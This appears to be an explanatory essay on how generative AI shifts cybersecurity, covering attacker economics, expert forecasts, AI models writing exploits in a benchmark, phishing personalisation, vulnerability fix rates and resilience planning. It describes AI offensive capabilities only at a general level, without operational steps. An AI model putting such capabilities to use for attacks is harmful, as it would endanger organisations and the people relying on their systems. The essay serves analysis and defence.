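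In the 2025 paper, the Wissenschaftliche Arbeitsgruppe Nationaler Cyber-Sicherheitsrat writes that generative AI might destroy attackers' business models in the medium to long term. Preparing an effective attack would then cost much more than the attacker could expect to earn. The group says this needs trustworthy AI and much more research. It mentions "very encouraging" approaches but does not name any. In its conclusion, the group more cautiously adds that AI might substantially impair these business models rather than destroy them.

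Eckert and Ploss had already written in the 2022 acatech paper that an organisation can usually avoid being targeted by cybercriminals if an attack takes more effort than it is worth. But a criminal who gives up on a well-protected company can attack a weaker one instead. To destroy the criminal's business, defenders would have to make it unprofitable to attack most potential victims, including small firms and municipalities.

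An attack pays if its chance of success multiplied by its yield exceeds its cost. Suppose a successful attack brings in $10,000 and each attempt costs $100. Attacks then pay if more than 1% succeed. If AI cuts the cost to $10, defenders must push the success rate below 0.1% to make them unprofitable again. An attacker who succeeds in 5 out of 1,000 attempts takes in $50,000. At $100 per attempt he loses $50,000, but at $10 he makes $40,000, even though his attacks succeed no more often.

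AI can also make attacks more likely to succeed. At Science Media Center Germany's May press briefing, *Wie verändert künstliche Intelligenz Cybersicherheit?* (2026), Konrad Rieck, who leads a research group on machine learning and security at the Technical University of Berlin, described a study due to appear that August. His team found that personalising phishing emails nearly tripled the share of people who clicked on them. The team used open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The result supports Eckert and Müller's 2023 prediction better than the California experiment, which had no emails for comparison. But Rieck pointed out that people who click don't necessarily enter their personal data.

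Some real prices are in the range of the example. The policy institute cep puts the cost of an attack at about €75, based on an estimate of £65 by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). GPT-6.2 Astra's typical run in the UK AI Security Institute's test cost $168. These prices alone don't show whether such attacks are profitable, which also depends on how often they succeed against real victims and how much they bring in. Criminals also have other costs, such as laundering the money, which AI may not reduce as much.

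The calculation matters less for attackers who aren't after money. A state-sponsored group may spend far more on espionage or sabotage than it could earn from them. The working group seems to allow for this, since it hopes to ruin the business of "broad circles" of attackers rather than all of them.

### Who has the advantage

In June 2025, the month the discussion paper appeared, Ciaran Martin (2025), in *Does the digital security equilibrium hold under AI?*, asked whether an uneasy balance in cyberspace would last. There had been plenty of harm, but the global catastrophes that many people predicted had not happened. Martin was the first head of the NCSC and is now a professor at Oxford. In an interview, Computer Weekly's *Ciaran Martin* (2025), the magazine summarises the three conditions that he thinks have maintained this balance:

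- Computer systems on which lives depend, such as air traffic control, tend to have fail-safes.
- The most dangerous capabilities belong to the most capable actors, who tend to be fairly rational and wary of escalation.
- Advanced code that people can use to do harm can normally also do good, which offsets the harm.

Martin thinks AI calls the last two into question. He expects it to make disruptive attacks much cheaper and easier, though not to give attackers "magic new tools", and he worries most about powerful capabilities reaching new actors. He is still optimistic about defence. Both sides scan for vulnerabilities, attackers to exploit them and defenders to patch them, and he believes this should favour defenders on the whole. When the interviewer asked who had the advantage, he said it was too early to tell.

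Martin addresses a different question from the working group. Ransomware could be very profitable without upsetting the balance he describes, as long as nobody caused a catastrophe. He also puts more weight on incentives. He expects that if governments give companies good reasons to take security seriously, the companies will buy the innovative products already on the market and defenders will win.

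Eleven months later, at the Science Media Center briefing, Rieck was more definite. He thought attackers had an advantage for now, but not a huge one. He said people would have to get through a wave of newly discovered flaws, after which systems would probably be more secure. He argued that the flaws were already in the software and that each discovery could reduce the number left.

The other two speakers were less willing to predict how it would end. Thorsten Holz, a scientific director at the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in Bochum, expected one to three difficult years while people learned to deal with the new flaws. Jonas Geiping, who leads a research group on AI safety in Tübingen, expected security to become more expensive for everyone. To be safe, a company might have to run the most expensive model on its own software for months before everyone else could use that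 model. If he is right, AI will raise costs for both attackers and defenders, and companies that can't afford enough computing power will remain easy targets.

Rieck's forecast also depends on whether people or AI will write future software. He and Geiping agreed that AI-written programs were often less secure than those written by human experts. Geiping thought this would no longer be true in two or three years. Until then, AI may be introducing flaws into software even as it helps to find existing ones.

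### Can people fix flaws as fast as AI finds them?

In April 2026 the American company Anthropic presented Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusually strong hacking abilities. Anthropic gave access only to selected organisations so that they could secure their software first. According to Steininger (2026), in *Wie KI die Cybersecurity transformiert*, the US government also imposed export restrictions on models based on Mythos and lifted them on 1 July. For German defenders, this was an example of the dependence on foreign suppliers that Eckert's group wanted to reduce.

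Holz and his colleagues had developed a test of how well such models exploit flaws. In each of just over 900 tasks, a model received a program and an input that made it crash. Without human help, the model had to write an exploit that let it run its own code. Mythos Preview succeeded in about 160 tasks and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in about 120. The targets included the Chrome browser and the core of the Linux operating system, where a human expert might need days or weeks to write an exploit. When the researchers switched on protections in the targets, the models still succeeded sometimes, but less often. Anthropic and OpenAI ran the test on their own models, and Holz's team analysed the results.

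The research group Epoch AI reached a similar conclusion in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), a review of the public evidence. It found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but could not tell how much better Mythos was at finding them in practice. The difference matters because exploits are more obviously useful to attackers. Rieck pointed out that defenders can benefit too, since a working exploit proves that a suspected flaw is real.

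Defenders have used Mythos to find flaws. According to Holz, it found about 270 in software from Mozilla, the maker of Firefox, and Mozilla patched them within weeks. Geiping said that the maintainers of other widely used programs, such as FFmpeg and cURL, had also confirmed real flaws, although AI companies tend to count flaws generously.

Elsewhere the repairs are much slower. Anthropic keeps a public list of flaws that its AI has found. In November 2026 the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By that count, only about 4% had been fixed. Mozilla alone made 270 repairs, so the list either leaves some out or counts them differently, and the true share may be higher. Some reports may also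 have been too recent for maintainers to have acted on them.

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026) reports that the number of vulnerabilities recorded in 2026 had passed 100,000 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. VulnCheck attributed most of the increase to AI. The share that attackers exploit stayed near 1.4%, so the number they exploited also about doubled.

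None of these counts shows whether attackers or defenders are faster. To find out, researchers would have to compare how long users take to install a fix with how long attackers take to exploit the flaw. They could also test Rieck's forecast by searching the same programs with each new model. If the forecast is right, later models should find fewer serious flaws in software that earlier models have already checked.

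Even then, some flaws would remain. Rieck says he can prove that such models will never find every vulnerability. In Holz's test, each model solved some tasks that others could not, so a company that checks its software with one model may miss a flaw that an attacker finds with another.

### Are ordinary protections still enough?

In her January 2025 talk, Eckert considered ransomware, unauthorised access and social engineering still the biggest threats to companies, and she recommended standard measures against them. She listed automated, personalised AI attacks and deepfakes among the trends but did not propose special defences against them.

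Eckert claimed only that standard measures can protect against many "standard attacks" if companies know which measures they need and how to use them correctly. She said that protecting a few isolated points is useless and that adding more controls doesn't necessarily help. She suggested that companies use legal requirements as a guide, since the same basic measures satisfy many overlapping rules.

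The NCSC's November 2026 report is the best evidence for her view. It described a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI, who combined automated tools with cheap open models or with illicitly resold access to other models. According to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026), the agency considered the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent, but not novel. It said good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen.

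Stopping nearly all attacks is less reassuring when the number of attacks rises. If good practice stops 99 out of 100 attempts and attackers make ten times as many, ten times as many will succeed. The agency can also judge only the attacks it knows about, and the most skilful attackers may be the best at avoiding detection.

Ordinary protections also failed to stop the two Astra models in the British test, although nobody was defending that network. It was hardly a standard attack, so it does not refute Eckert, but such attacks may soon become common. In May Holz expected open-weight models to reach the level of Mythos within six months to a year, and Geiping thought it might take only four to six months. In October Epoch AI estimated the gap at about six months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026). Criminals may therefore soon be able to run models as capable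 as Mythos Preview on their own computers, where no company can block their requests.

Defenders can use the same models. Rieck thought people often forgot this, and he wanted more pressure on software companies to check their products with the latest technology. Holz said large companies were already doing so, but smaller ones might lack the expertise or the money.

Investigators could help settle the question by recording which standard measures each victim had in place. If most victims lacked them, the main problem would still be that organisations don't apply protections they know about, as Eckert and Ploss described in 2022. If AI-assisted attackers increasingly broke into organisations that had followed Eckert's advice, standard measures would no longer be enough.

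### Prevention or resilience

Eckert has long said that some attacks will succeed whatever defenders do. In February 2026 she told *Akademie Aktuell*, the magazine of the Bavarian Academy of Sciences, that Germany was underprepared for attacks on critical infrastructure. In the interview, *Das ganze Innovations-Ökosystem braucht einen Ruck* (2026), she argues that energy, transport and health services can't seal themselves off completely because they need to be open and connected to work, so the aim should be resilience above all, as well as protection.

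Eckert says this requires alternative energy sources, backup communication networks and duplicate IT systems, for example in hospitals. If one municipal utility fails, others should be able to step in. Operators also need to isolate the affected parts without stopping everything else, and to shut systems down and restart them in a controlled way. She says this thinking is already established in IT, but cost often prevents its use in critical infrastructure.

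At an event in April 2023 where Eckert spoke, the head of IT at Munich's municipal utility explained that it divides its networks into very small segments, which staff can switch off individually to contain an attack (acatech, 2023). The utility also has slow copper lines alongside its fibre-optic network. Eckert said at the same event that the purpose of cybersecurity is to protect systems and minimise damage. Her emphasis on resilience is not a response to generative AI, since the 2022 paper also called for emergency plans. It wanted them beyond critical infrastructure too, because smaller organisations can be essential to the systems around them.

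It does fit the argument about attackers' costs, however, because resilience can lower an attack's yield, while prevention lowers its chance of success. In the example above, suppose good backups let most victims refuse to pay a ransom, so the average yield falls from $10,000 to $1,000. Even at $10 per attempt, an attack would then be profitable only if its chance of success exceeded 1%, the same threshold as before AI made it cheaper.

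Backups do not help against every kind of attack. A company can use them to restore encrypted files, but criminals who have stolen copies can still demand money for not publishing them. A saboteur may also be satisfied with a few hours of disruption. Prevention remains essential in such cases, and Eckert does not suggest giving it up.

Martin also thinks companies need stronger incentives to invest in resilience. He told Computer Weekly that British law had for years required companies to do much to protect personal data but little to keep services running. He considered Marks and Spencer, the retailer that suffered a serious attack in 2025, a well-run company, so he asked what the law had required it to prioritise.

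Evidence could help organisations decide how to divide a limited budget between the two aims. Researchers could compare similar organisations by how often attackers get in, how long basic services are down and how much each incident costs in total. Operators who regularly practise shutting down and restarting their systems would learn before an attack whether their emergency plans work.

In the same interview, Eckert calls the term "dual use" outdated because almost every technology in computer science has more than one use from the start. A knife can cut cucumbers or serve as a weapon, depending on the intention and context. She proposes "Dual Use by Design", which means considering both civilian and military uses from the beginning of development. A military drone, for instance, might need a more robust power supply. She would leave much of this work to special centres where researchers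 deliberately choose such projects.

The idea resembles the problem of AI helping both attackers and defenders, but Eckert does not apply it to AI attacks. The interview took place about two months before Anthropic presented Mythos Preview. A brief search found no public statement by her on Mythos or the other AI models released later in 2026.
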